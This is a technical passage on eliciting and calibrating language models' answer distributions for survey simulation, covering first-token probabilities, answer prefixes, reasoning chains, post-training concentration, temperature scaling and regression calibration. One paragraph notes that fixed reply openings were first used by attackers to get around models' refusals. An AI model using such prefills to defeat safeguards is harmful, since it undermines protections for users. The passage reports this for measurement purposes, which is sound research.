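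In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about five in a trillion. Rescaling still turned those five probabilities into a complete forecast. When the researchers let the model write freely, it answered the quoted question with "A" and then wrote "50" on the next line. A survey researcher who quotes a question and asks what share of people would choose an answer could easily make the same mistake of rescaling the numbers' probabilities when the model's first token answers the quoted question.

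The median share of probability on the permitted numbers was below one half in each of the nine models that Guo and colleagues tested with this prompt. In the three smaller Qwen3 models, deleting the quoted question's own instruction stopped the replies from starting with an answer letter.

A low share is a warning sign, but the reading can still be useful. In another test, the Qwen3 models judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were correct, and the words "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most five in 100 million. After rescaling, those probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

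Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off. Guo and colleagues flag a median share below 0.5. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) measured the probability models gave each number when asked for a random one, and excluded cases where the probabilities of valid answers totalled less than 0.10. Both limits are too lenient for estimating the proportion of people who would choose each answer, since a share of 0.5 allows an error of up to 50 percentage points. A researcher who wants to keep this error below 5 points without reading the replies needs a share of at least 0.95 on each question.

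Even a high share can mislead if the first token isn't the whole answer. Ansari therefore multiplies the probability of each number by the probability that the reply stops there, which separates the answer "1" from the start of "17". The same step would separate the answer "A" from the start of "A possible answer could be C". If "A" has a first-token probability of 0.30 and the reply then ends a tenth of the time, the answer "A" on its own has a probability of 0.03.

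Options that share a first token cause a related error. Guo and colleagues tested a rating prompt that lacked a space before the answer. Adding a space to the start of each option raised the options' combined probability in Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five options then began with the same space token, so the first token's probability could no longer be used to tell them apart.

### Answer prefixes and restricted replies

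Another remedy is to write the start of the model's reply, as Durmus and colleagues did. Cappelletti and colleagues tested this on eight post-trained models, starting each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table shows how often the most probable next token was a valid option letter on MMLU questions.

| Model | Without the opening | With the opening |
|---|---|---|
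| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

The opening nearly solved the problem for Llama, but Phi-4 still started most replies with something else. The opening generally improved the accuracy of first-token answers more than an extra instruction to answer only with an option did. All the questions had a correct answer, so the results may not carry over to opinion surveys, where models may be more likely to refuse or add a comment.

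An opening can also leave the valid answers with almost no probability. When Ansari began the reply of a post-trained Mistral 7B model with "Answer: ", valid numbers had a combined probability below 0.0001. Guo and colleagues found that Mistral and another model, Falcon, often generated a space first because the prompt didn't end with one. Adding the space to the prompt made a digit the most likely next token. Because small formatting details can have such large effects, a researcher should measure the unassigned probability again after adding an opening.

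Guo and colleagues' own opening, "Out of 100 such readers, about", raised the median share of probability on the permitted numbers above one half in all nine models. In Qwen3-4B, it rose from almost zero to 0.999. But the forecasts were still weak. Across three Qwen3 models, the average score for separating readers who answered correctly from those who didn't rose from 0.49 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The average squared error was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%. In Ahnert and colleagues' survey tests, the opening "My answer is" improved the fit to German election surveys but not to the American one.

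A fixed opening also changes what the researcher measures. Attackers first used such openings to get around models' refusals, and the openings can have the same effect in a survey. The resulting probabilities describe the answers a model gives when it can't easily decline. That may be acceptable for estimating public opinion, but an audit of how a chatbot treats its users should count the refusals. An opening such as "The correct option is" also suggests that an opinion question has a correct answer.

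Restricting the reply to option letters does even less to solve the problem. If each option is a single token, the software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest, which is the same calculation as in the second row of the invented example. The model would now write "A" 60% of the time, matching the rescaled probability, but only because the restriction changes the written answers. Without the restriction, only 12% of them would be A.

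The direct check is to let the model reply freely to a sample of the questions, perhaps 100 times each, and compare how often it gives each answer with that answer's first-token probability. Classifying the replies needn't take much labelling. Wang and colleagues' classifier for OpinionQA replies reached 96% accuracy after training on 80 labelled examples.

### Models that reason before answering

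A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning before its answer, so its first token is almost never one of the answer options. Ansari found that, with Qwen3-0.6B's default settings, the marker that opens the reasoning had a probability of 0.99965, and the valid answers had a combined probability of about six in a quadrillion.

One workaround for reasoning models is to insert an empty reasoning block and read the next token. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) does this to classify replies from their first token, and Ansari similarly switches off Qwen3's reasoning. The resulting probabilities are usable, but they measure how the model answers without reasoning, which may differ from how it answers in normal use.

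Reading the letters after the reasoning ties the result to one particular chain. If the chain ends by arguing for A, the next token will almost certainly be "A", even if another run would have argued for B. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the distribution over all possible chains. With z for a chain of reasoning,

P(answer) = Σ P(z) × P(answer given z)

where the sum runs over every chain the model could write.

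Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning chains favour A and end with a probability of 0.98 on A, while the other 40% favour B and end with 0.03 on A. A researcher who reads the probabilities after only one chain will get either 0.98 or 0.03. Both are far from the model's overall probability of answering A, which is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) found this concentration in seven models on MMLU. These weren't specialised reasoning models, so the researchers asked them either to answer directly or to think step by step first. Every model gave its chosen letter a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger when the answer was wrong. Better answers can't fully explain the increase, because the gap between confidence and accuracy grew in all seven models even on questions where the model chose the same letter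 both ways. In one case, the probability of the chosen letter rose by about 10 percentage points although the written reasoning was muddled and added nothing useful.

Stopping a model partway through its reasoning gives another distribution of answers. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) paused models at several points in a chain of reasoning and sampled many continuations from each. In one example, 12 was the most likely answer at first, but 18 later overtook it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that a single chain is not enough to study how a reasoning model reaches its decisions.

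To estimate the overall distribution, a researcher can generate many independent chains, read the option probabilities after each one and average them. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) also combines answer probabilities from independent chains, but to concentrate the distribution on the most likely answers. A researcher estimating population shares should use the plain average.

Averaging over chains removes most of the compute savings from using log-probabilities. In the example with 60% and 40% of chains, the average over 20 chains would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Counting the 20 written answers would typically be off by about 11, and it would work even when a model's interface doesn't return log-probabilities.

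## Why most of the probability goes to one option

A post-trained model often puts nearly all the probability on one option, even when its first token is its answer. Santurkar and colleagues found this with text-davinci-003.

Researchers have proposed several causes. Post-training may narrow all of a model's distributions. It may train the model to play a single character, an AI assistant, that imitates other people poorly. Or the model may treat a survey question as a request for the best answer and assign most of the probability to that answer.

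### What rewards do to the probabilities

Developers often finish training a model by rewarding its replies, with a penalty that keeps its probabilities from moving too far from where they started. Write bₖ for the probability of option k before this training, qₖ for its probability afterwards and rₖ for its reward. The training maximises

Σₖ qₖ rₖ − β Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / bₖ)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones, and β sets its weight.

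*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few steps. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a term λ(Σₖ qₖ − 1) and sets the derivative for each option to zero:

rₖ − β(log(qₖ / bₖ) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging shows that log qₖ equals log bₖ + rₖ/β plus a constant that is the same for every option. Exponentiating and rescaling gives

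qₖ = bₖ exp(rₖ / β) / Σⱼ bⱼ exp(rⱼ / β)

The training therefore multiplies each starting probability by exp(rₖ/β). Physicists call the result the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a model initially gives four options probabilities of 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, exactly matching the public, and the first option earns a reward 1 higher than the others. At β = 0.2, this multiplies the first option's weight by exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148.4, relative to the others. Its weight becomes 0.40 × 148.4 ≈ 59.4, while the other three still add up to 0.60, so its final probability is 59.4/60.0, or 99%.

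| | First option | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 64.4% | 20.7% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| β = 0.5 | 83.1% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| β = 0.2 | 99.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.99% | 0.004% | 0.002% | 0.001% |

Only the ratio of the reward advantage to β matters, so an advantage of 0.1 at β = 0.02 also gives the favoured option 99%. If all four options earn the same reward, the probabilities don't change. The favoured option doesn't need to start out popular. The same ratio would raise the fourth option from 10% to 94%.

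*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that probabilities end up proportional to rewards.

### Where real training differs

The 99% is an illustration, since outsiders rarely know the rewards or the value of β for a commercial model. Rewards apply to whole replies, so the final probability of the letter A depends on every reply that begins with it. Training may also stop well before the optimum. And developers have usually already trained the starting model on example answers, a stage the formula doesn't cover.

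The formula also assumes that the model can reach any set of probabilities. Under that assumption, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every option with some probability at the start still has some at the optimum. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, but the proof doesn't rule out a model that puts 99.99% of the probability on one option.

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), valid replies earn 1 and all others earn 0, so the optimal model keeps its original variety among the valid replies. The paper makes a qualitative prediction about a model that can't reach this optimum. When β is small, any gain in validity outweighs the loss of variety, so the model will repeat one valid reply, which is the easiest way to be valid almost every time. This probably matters more for long replies than for option letters, since a model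 can easily divide its probability among four letters in any proportion.

### Models that know the right distribution

Rewards could explain why most of the probability goes to one option on questions where raters prefer one answer, but Jang and colleagues show that this also happens when no answer is better than another. Using an extended version of Meister and colleagues' biased-coin test, they told GPT-4o how often to give each answer, asked for a single answer, and repeated the request 200 times.

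| Target in the prompt | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% | A 100% |
| A 30%, B 70% | B 100% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 98%, 2%, 1% |
| 1 and 5 equally often, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 100% |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | First option 100% |
| 1 to 5 equally often | Most common answer 94% |

The model clearly used the prompt, because its answer moved from A to B when the percentages did, and it never gave the forbidden 2, 3 or 4. But it used the percentages to pick one answer.

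The log-probabilities of A and B should differ by 0.85 for a 70/30 split, but GPT-4o's also favored one option too heavily, with a gap of 14.75. Without the percentages in the prompt, the gap was 6.50, so adding the instruction to answer B 30% of the time made B far less likely. Turning a gap of 14.75 into a 70/30 split would take a sampling temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

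GPT-4o also gave one answer most of the time when the choice was meant to be random. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of runs. When Jang and colleagues ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of runs.

Attempts to correct this bias by changing the prompt included reporting the model's past answers back to it, naming the bias, and supplying 20 examples in the right proportions. Across five targets, the total variation distance averaged 0.52 with the plain prompt and at least 0.43 with each correction. It was 0.03 when the model instead wrote a list of 20 answers or stated the percentages.

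One failed correction was to prompt GPT-4o to draw a number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose the answer. For the 70/30 target, any number below 0.7 meant A. The model applied this rule correctly every time, but all its "random" numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A.

Newer models differ in how concentrated their answers are. GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer to the 70/30 target in 77% of runs, and its most common number from 1 to 100 in only 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer to the 70/30 target every time and always picked 47. Post-training therefore doesn't always produce extreme concentration, but written reasoning doesn't reliably prevent it. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, the eight reasoning models' repeated ratings varied less than people's, and the models seldom used the middle of the scale, where people disagreed most.

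### Which stage of training is responsible

Jang and colleagues also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. With instruction tuning, the average distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three failed on both targets with five options of unequal probability.

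Rewards alone do not easily explain Mistral's result. Its distance rose more than Llama's, although public descriptions of the model mention training on example answers but no rewards. OLMo-2's developers released a copy of the model after each training stage, and comparing these copies shows where the increase occurs.

| OLMo-2 7B after each stage | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
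| Training on example answers | 0.321 |
| Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 0.411 |
| Rewards for answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

About two fifths of the increase came from training on example answers, before the model had learned from any preferences or rewards. The stages build on one another, so these figures don't show what each would do alone. Training on example answers still minimises cross-entropy, which moves the model's probabilities towards the proportions in its training text. If the examples always answer an instruction in one approved way, those proportions are already concentrated, so training on them could plausibly concentrate the model's probabilities too.

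More training alone does not narrow the probabilities. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen base model trained further on trillions of non-instruction tokens, had a distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

In the most direct test, Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's parameters from the tuned model's and added different proportions of the difference to the base model, keeping the prompt the same. For Qwen2.5, the average probability of the top answer was 0.59 with none of the difference added, 0.64 with half, 0.85 with all of it and 0.95 with 125%. For OLMo-2, the probability rose just as steadily, but by less.

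This test uses the same prompt for the base and tuned models. In the simple comparison, the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts included none. With the same prompt, tuning increased Qwen's distance from the target by 0.26 instead of 0.34. The prompt format may therefore account for some of the original gap, but most of it comes from the parameters.

### A partial remedy

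On 100 OpinionQA questions, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer once as each of 100 personas. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the Pew results, compared with 0.22 when the model stated percentages. Choosing personas to match the people who answered each question didn't help (0.48).

Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, named after Argyle, first author on *Out of One, Many*, is meant for researchers who need a separate answer from each simulated person. It randomly changes the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. These changes lowered the distance from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of requests. Changing only spaces, punctuation and a short opening phrase had almost no effect.

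The gaps between Democratic and Republican personas became more realistic, as their correlation with the gaps in the Pew data rose from 0.57 to 0.68. This is better evidence of improvement than a lower distance from the survey, which would prove little on its own because nearly any extra variety brings a distribution concentrated on one option closer to a survey. Stated percentages were still much more accurate, so the method makes sense only when a single population estimate isn't enough.

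Jang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, changing how the model is trained, for example by rewarding a group of replies for matching a distribution instead of rewarding each reply separately.

### Base and post-trained models on real surveys

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested whether base models are also better at imitating survey respondents. They used three pairs of base and post-trained models and 59 four-option questions on economic issues from a 2019 Pew survey. The models answered for the general public and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

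In one task, each model answered 100 times as an individual, in its own words and without seeing the options. Another language model then matched each reply to an option, and agreed with a human judge 74% of the time. In the other task, the models stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the survey results.

| Model | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
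|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The uniform baseline scored 0.271, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.142 with stated percentages. In all three pairs, post-training made the model much worse at answering as an individual member of the public, but it made the two larger models better at stating what percentage of the public would choose each answer.

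The base models' individual answers were only about as accurate as the uniform baseline on this measure, beating it in 11 of 21 comparisons. On Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for near misses, they beat it in 20 of 21. The base models' advantage over the post-trained models is large mainly because the post-trained models did so badly, even with their sampling temperature raised to 1.5. At that temperature, the post-trained models' replies to a question were still 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies were, measured by shared pairs of neighbouring words.

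Base models were also better at predicting which groups disagree. For every pair of groups, Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the distance between the model's answers for the two groups with the distance between the groups' real answers. The rank correlation was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for post-trained models. The differences between groups were about 70% of their real size in base models' answers and about twice their real size in post-trained models' answers.

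An appendix repeats the comparison with first-token probabilities in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The base version had a smaller Wasserstein distance at every size. The 8-billion-parameter base model did best, while the 14-billion one was barely better than a uniform distribution, possibly because it was more biased toward certain positions.

These first-token results are weaker evidence than the written answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' answers were close to uniform after averaging over option orders, and an even distribution usually scores better than a concentrated one that favours the wrong option. A base model could therefore score better in this comparison without any information about the public. Evenness can't explain the group correlations, however, because a model that gave every group the same even answers would show no differences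 between groups.

### Consensus and disagreement

If post-training concentrates a model's answers, it should reduce accuracy most on questions that divide people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 45 models and 20 datasets covering opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests. Its score is 0 for the uniform baseline and 100 for a perfect match.

In a comparison of 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, tuning improved the score by up to 40 points where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as human answers became more varied and disappeared when their entropy reached about 80% of the maximum. Beyond that, tuning lowered the score. The correlation between the entropy of human answers and the average benefit was −0.94.

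Two features of this comparison make the evidence for a trade-off look stronger than it is. Hu and colleagues read token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned models for percentages, so the results combine the effect of tuning with the effect of the method. A base model that always gave near-uniform answers would also produce much the same pattern, for the same reason that such models seemed to agree with evenly divided groups in the census data.

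A smaller test kept the same tuned models and changed only the method. When option probabilities replaced stated percentages, every model tested did much worse, and many scored far below the uniform baseline, as in Meister and colleagues' tests.

Using regression, Hu and colleagues also estimated that tuning raised the score by 4.72 points overall. Less varied predictions lowered it by 1.74 points, while tuning's other effects raised it by 6.46, perhaps mostly through better instruction following. Because the tuned models' predictions were stated percentages, the 1.74-point loss probably understates the harm to log-probabilities.

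One explanation for the trade-off is the direction of the KL divergence, but the direction matters only when the model can't match its target distribution. Base training minimises KL(p‖q), where p is the distribution of the training text and q is the model's distribution. This heavily penalises the model for missing any common answer. Reward training minimises KL(q‖σ), where σ is the distribution that the rewards favour, and this penalises missing answers much less. Both divergences are zero when the two distributions match. With only four option letters, the model can match its target, so the concentration must come from the target itself, as in the example where a small difference in reward puts 99% of the probability on one option.

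The data used in further training seems to matter more than further training itself. Centaur-70B is the base model Llama-3.1-70B further trained on psychology experiments. It scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Unlike the instruction-tuned version, it still did better on questions that divided people than on those where they agreed.

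### Changes in what the models express

A model that merely became more certain would still favour the same answers as before. Post-training also changes which answers a model favours.

*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Each prompt described a person who likes, dislikes or feels neutral about a group, such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats, and the model completed the person's opinion. The study examined the text the models wrote, not their log-probabilities.

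The base models refused about 2% of the time, and the post-trained models refused up to ten times as often. With the same prompt, about 40% of the post-trained models' replies contained moral commentary, compared with about 1% of the base models'. The post-trained models also often replied as an AI assistant instead of as the person, and did this in almost a quarter of their replies even when the prompt told them not to, compared with fewer than 1% for the base models.

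Roughly a third of the base models' replies were negative about the group, as expected, since a third of the prompts described someone who disliked it. For the post-trained models, the share was about 9%. The two kinds of model behaved much more alike when the prompt described someone who liked the group. The differences were also much smaller when the question was about cargo shorts.

In a second study, the models simulated 1,322 real survey respondents using their characteristics, and chose four words to describe each US political party. The base models were more negative than the respondents, and post-training overcorrected, making the models less negative than the respondents. Post-training also moved the models further from people in how often they used extreme words, but closer in how often they mentioned social groups. It also made it easier to tell which party the simulated person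 supported.

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern by topic. Even the best models often did worse than the uniform baseline on questions about manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracies, which developers train assistants not to express.

### Weighing the explanations

To see how the three proposed causes differ, suppose a base model's answers to a three-option question are 50/30/20 for Democrats and 20/30/50 for Republicans. Cubing each probability and rescaling represents general narrowing. The assistant character prefers the second option, so that option's probability is multiplied by ten before rescaling. A model that looks for the best answer picks the most common answer in each group.

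| | Democrats | Republicans | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50/30/20 | 20/30/50 | 0.30 |
| General narrowing | 78/17/5 | 5/17/78 | 0.73 |
| Assistant character | 14/81/5 | 5/81/14 | 0.08 |
| Best answer | 100/0/0 | 0/0/100 | 1.00 |

Grief-Albert and colleagues favour an explanation based on the Persona Selection Model, a theory by Marks, Lindsey and Olah that post-training steers a model towards a single assistant character. A post-trained model that answers as a Republican would then be an assistant imitating a Republican, and its answers would vary less because one character produces them all. That character would also be good at estimating percentages, since a helpful assistant answers factual questions using what it knows. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler explanation, a loss of entropy, could also account for their results.

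Their finding that post-trained models double the differences between groups is evidence against the idea that the assistant's own opinions influence every answer, because that would make the groups more alike. The doubling could also come from the assistant answering as a stereotype of each group, but it isn't good evidence of stereotyping, because narrowing alone also exaggerates group differences, as the table shows.

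General narrowing has the strongest support as the main cause. It appears with numbers and arbitrary letters, where opinions hardly matter, and it grows steadily as more of the tuning is added to the base model. But it doesn't explain why post-trained models avoid negative opinions in particular. Either the character account or the reward formula explains that better, since both allow training to favour specific answers.

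The best-answer account is harder to judge. It fits GPT-4o's response to the 70/30 instruction, and some survey prompts invite such a reading. Grief-Albert and colleagues asked post-trained models for "the response" that a person with a given attribute would give. But their prompt for the general public asked for the full range of American opinion, and the two larger models' errors were about as large with that prompt. The failed corrections in Jang and colleagues' study also suggest that clearer wording isn't enough. Changing the parameters while keeping the prompt the same doesn't show whether the account is right, because training can change how a model interprets the same words.

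A better test would compare the option probabilities of a base model (bₖ) and its post-trained version (qₖ), averaged over option orders, for many groups and topics. The log ratio log(qₖ/bₖ) measures how much post-training raised or lowered each option's probability. If general narrowing is the cause, options that were already likely should gain, by an amount that depends only on their starting probability. The same options should gain whichever group the prompt describes if the cause is an assistant's preferences.

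Researchers could test the best-answer account by asking the same model for a group's most common answer and, separately, for the answer of one randomly chosen member. If the model concentrates its probability only because it is selecting the best answer, the second prompt should restore most of the spread. Repeating both prompts after each stage of OLMo's training would show whether training on example answers and training with rewards narrow the probabilities in the same way. Grief-Albert and colleagues also suggest checking whether prompts about different groups activate shared internal representations, as the single-character account predicts.

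## Correcting the probabilities with temperature scaling and human data

A model whose probabilities are too concentrated may still rank the answers correctly. Researchers who have real survey answers to some questions can use them to correct the model's probabilities for other questions. The correction can be a single number, a small regression on the model's outputs, or further training of the model.

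### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every log-probability by the same positive number T before exponentiating and rescaling:

qₖ(T) = exp(ℓₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and temperatures below 1 sharpen it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that entropy rises steadily with temperature.

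In the earlier worked example, the model's distribution was 82/14/3/1 and people's was 40/35/15/10. At a temperature of 2, the square roots of the model's probabilities are 0.906, 0.374, 0.173 and 0.100, which add up to 1.553. Dividing each by 1.553 gives 58/24/11/6.

| Temperature | Model's distribution | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 82/14/3/1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 58/24/11/6 | 0.18 |
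| 3 | 47/26/16/11 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 41/27/18/14 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 31/26/22/20 | 0.18 |
| Approaching infinity | 25/25/25/25 | 0.25 |

No temperature brings the distance below about 0.08, even though the model ranks the options correctly. The second option's share should be 35%, but it never exceeds 27%.

Flattening also changes the average answer. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, the model's average is 1.23 before scaling and 1.90 at a temperature of 3, while people's average is 1.95. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) makes the same point about averages and reports that lowering the temperature increased the error with every kind of prompt it tested.

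### When the model ranks the options wrongly

Suppose the model also gives 82/14/3/1 on a second question, but people answer 15/55/20/10. No positive temperature can put the second option above the first. Any distribution that keeps the second option no higher than the first has a total variation distance of at least 0.20 from people's answers. The distribution 35/35/20/10, for example, is exactly 0.20 away.

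Temperature scaling can't reduce the error even to 0.20 here, because it can't set each answer's share separately. The lowest error it reaches is about 0.28, at a temperature between 5 and 6. The uniform baseline has an error of 0.30, so scaling has removed most of the error by flattening most of the differences between the model's probabilities.

A more flexible correction, matrix scaling, replaces each log-probability with a weighted sum of all of them plus a constant. It can change the order of the options, but with four options it has 20 numbers to fit instead of one, so it needs more data. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the top answer. Any other linear correction that can fix the order of the options on some questions can therefore make it wrong on others. Matrix scaling also makes the same adjustment to option B on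 every question, which makes sense for a letter bias but not for a mistake about one topic.

Another way to change the order of the answers is to combine the log-probabilities with stated percentages, which often have a different top answer. Liu and colleagues learned weights for such a mixture. On a utility score they defined, the log-probabilities alone scored 0.39 at a temperature of 0 and 0.53 at a temperature of 2, but the mixture scored higher at every temperature.

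### Choosing the temperature

Researchers usually fit the temperature on a calibration set, a separate set of questions with known answers, by minimising the cross-entropy between people's answers and the scaled probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best value is easy to find and, except in unusual cases, unique. At that value, the average log loss on people's answers equals the average loss expected if the scaled probabilities were correct. Because this equality holds only on average, the probabilities can still be too flat on some questions and too concentrated on others.

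If researchers choose the temperature using the answers to the test questions, the score is only an upper bound on performance, because no temperature chosen without those answers could score better on the same questions. Someone predicting a survey that hasn't taken place has no answers to use. This is why Meister and colleagues' scaled scores were optimistic, and why Bang and colleagues fitted their constants on other surveys.

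The gap may be small when the calibration questions resemble the new ones, since a single temperature can't be fitted separately to each answer, but it can be large when the questions differ. Suppose a researcher picks a temperature of 3 because it works on divisive questions, then applies it to a question that people answer 90/6/3/1. If the model again gives 82/14/3/1, scaling increases the total variation distance between the model's distribution and people's answers from 0.08 to 0.43.

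Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, measured how much the choice of temperature matters for a small post-trained Llama model on OpinionQA. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 without scaling and 0.17 with one temperature for all questions. It fell to 0.11 when each question had its own temperature, but finding that temperature requires the human answers the researcher wants to predict.

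### Changing the sampling temperature

Commercial interfaces let users set a sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, tried settings of about 0, 0.8 and 2 on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model judged whether 101 texts from each of three datasets were offensive or abusive. The researchers then compared its yes/no distribution with that of human annotators' votes. The table gives the total variation distance between the two distributions.

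| Dataset | Stated percentages | Ten sampled answers, temperature about 0 | Ten sampled answers, temperature 2 | Log-probabilities, any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech about Brexit | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Abuse in conversations | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Offensive texts on several topics | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Pavlovic and Poesio conclude that sampling and log-probabilities with "simple parameter adjustments" can match human opinion better than stated percentages, but the adjustments did little. Raising the temperature clearly improved sampling on one dataset and slightly worsened it on another. The log-probability scores barely changed, probably because the interface returns log-probabilities calculated before it applies the temperature. A researcher who wants to scale them therefore has to apply the temperature formula to the returned values.

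Stated percentages did much worse here than in the opinion surveys, probably because a concentrated distribution was often correct. Annotators agreed completely on 42% to 86% of texts, depending on the dataset. Some texts had only two annotators, so the vote share could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. These results are weak evidence about large opinion surveys.

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more random but doesn't add missing information about people. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) measured the entropy of answers to a six-item personality questionnaire. People's answers averaged 2.20 bits, while answers from a model given no description of a person averaged 1.24 bits. Giving the model data from one other questionnaire raised its average to 2.01 bits, and no increase in temperature had a comparable effect.

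### Supervised calibration

*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single temperature with a regression that predicts people's share for an option from the model's share. If the model gives four options 60%, 20%, 20% and 0%, and people's shares are 25%, 50%, 10% and 15%, the question gives the regression four training pairs, one per option, starting with 60% and 25%. On a new question, the method corrects the model's share for each option and rescales the results to sum to 100%.

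The regression doesn't take the question or the option as input, so it applies the same correction to equal shares. In the 15/55/20/10 example, it couldn't identify the option with 14% as the popular one.

The study covered 15 models and 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. The three main methods of getting a distribution were asking the model to state percentages, asking it the same question five times, and asking it five paraphrases of the prompt. Calibration improved OpinionQA's alignment score in 94.8% of the combinations of dataset, model and method, and the average improvement was 16.3%. It helped stated percentages least, since they were usually the best before calibration.

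A smaller test used log-probabilities from four Llama models. When the prompt named no group, calibration raised their average alignment score from 64.1 to 83.4 out of 100 on the World Values Survey and from 81.3 to 86.8 on OpinionQA. Calibrated log-probabilities did best in 10 of the 24 settings that Kambhatla and colleagues compared.

The regression usually needed only 1 to 10 labelled examples. Each example is one group's full answer distribution for one question, so ten examples could come from ten questions or from ten groups answering the same question. A regression trained on two of the datasets also improved scores on the third in 85.5% to 92.8% of settings.

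Needing so little data is less impressive if the regression mainly flattens the model's probabilities. On the World Values Survey, 25 of the 44 results without group information were exactly 80.3 after calibration, for models as different as Claude, Llama and Mistral. If a regression predicts the same share for every option, rescaling produces the uniform distribution regardless of the model's probabilities, so 80.3 is probably the uniform baseline's score. If so, many of the largest improvements came from discarding the model's estimate, and the calibrated log-probabilities beat that baseline by only about 3 points.

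Calibration also lowered some groups' scores. The average score for five models' stated percentages rose from 73.3 to 83.9 for South America but fell from 85.6 to 82.6 for Australia and New Zealand. Applying the same correction to every group tends to help where the model's estimates were far off and hurt where they were already close.

### Training the model on survey shares

Fine-tuning can learn a different correction for each kind of question because it changes how the model processes the question and the description of the group. For every training example, the program reads the probabilities of the option letters and computes KL(p‖q), where p is the survey distribution and q is the model's. It then adjusts the model to reduce this loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to option k's logit is simply

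qₖ − pₖ

In the worked example, the four derivatives are 0.42, −0.21, −0.12 and −0.09. Training therefore lowers the first letter's logit and raises the other three, each in proportion to its error.

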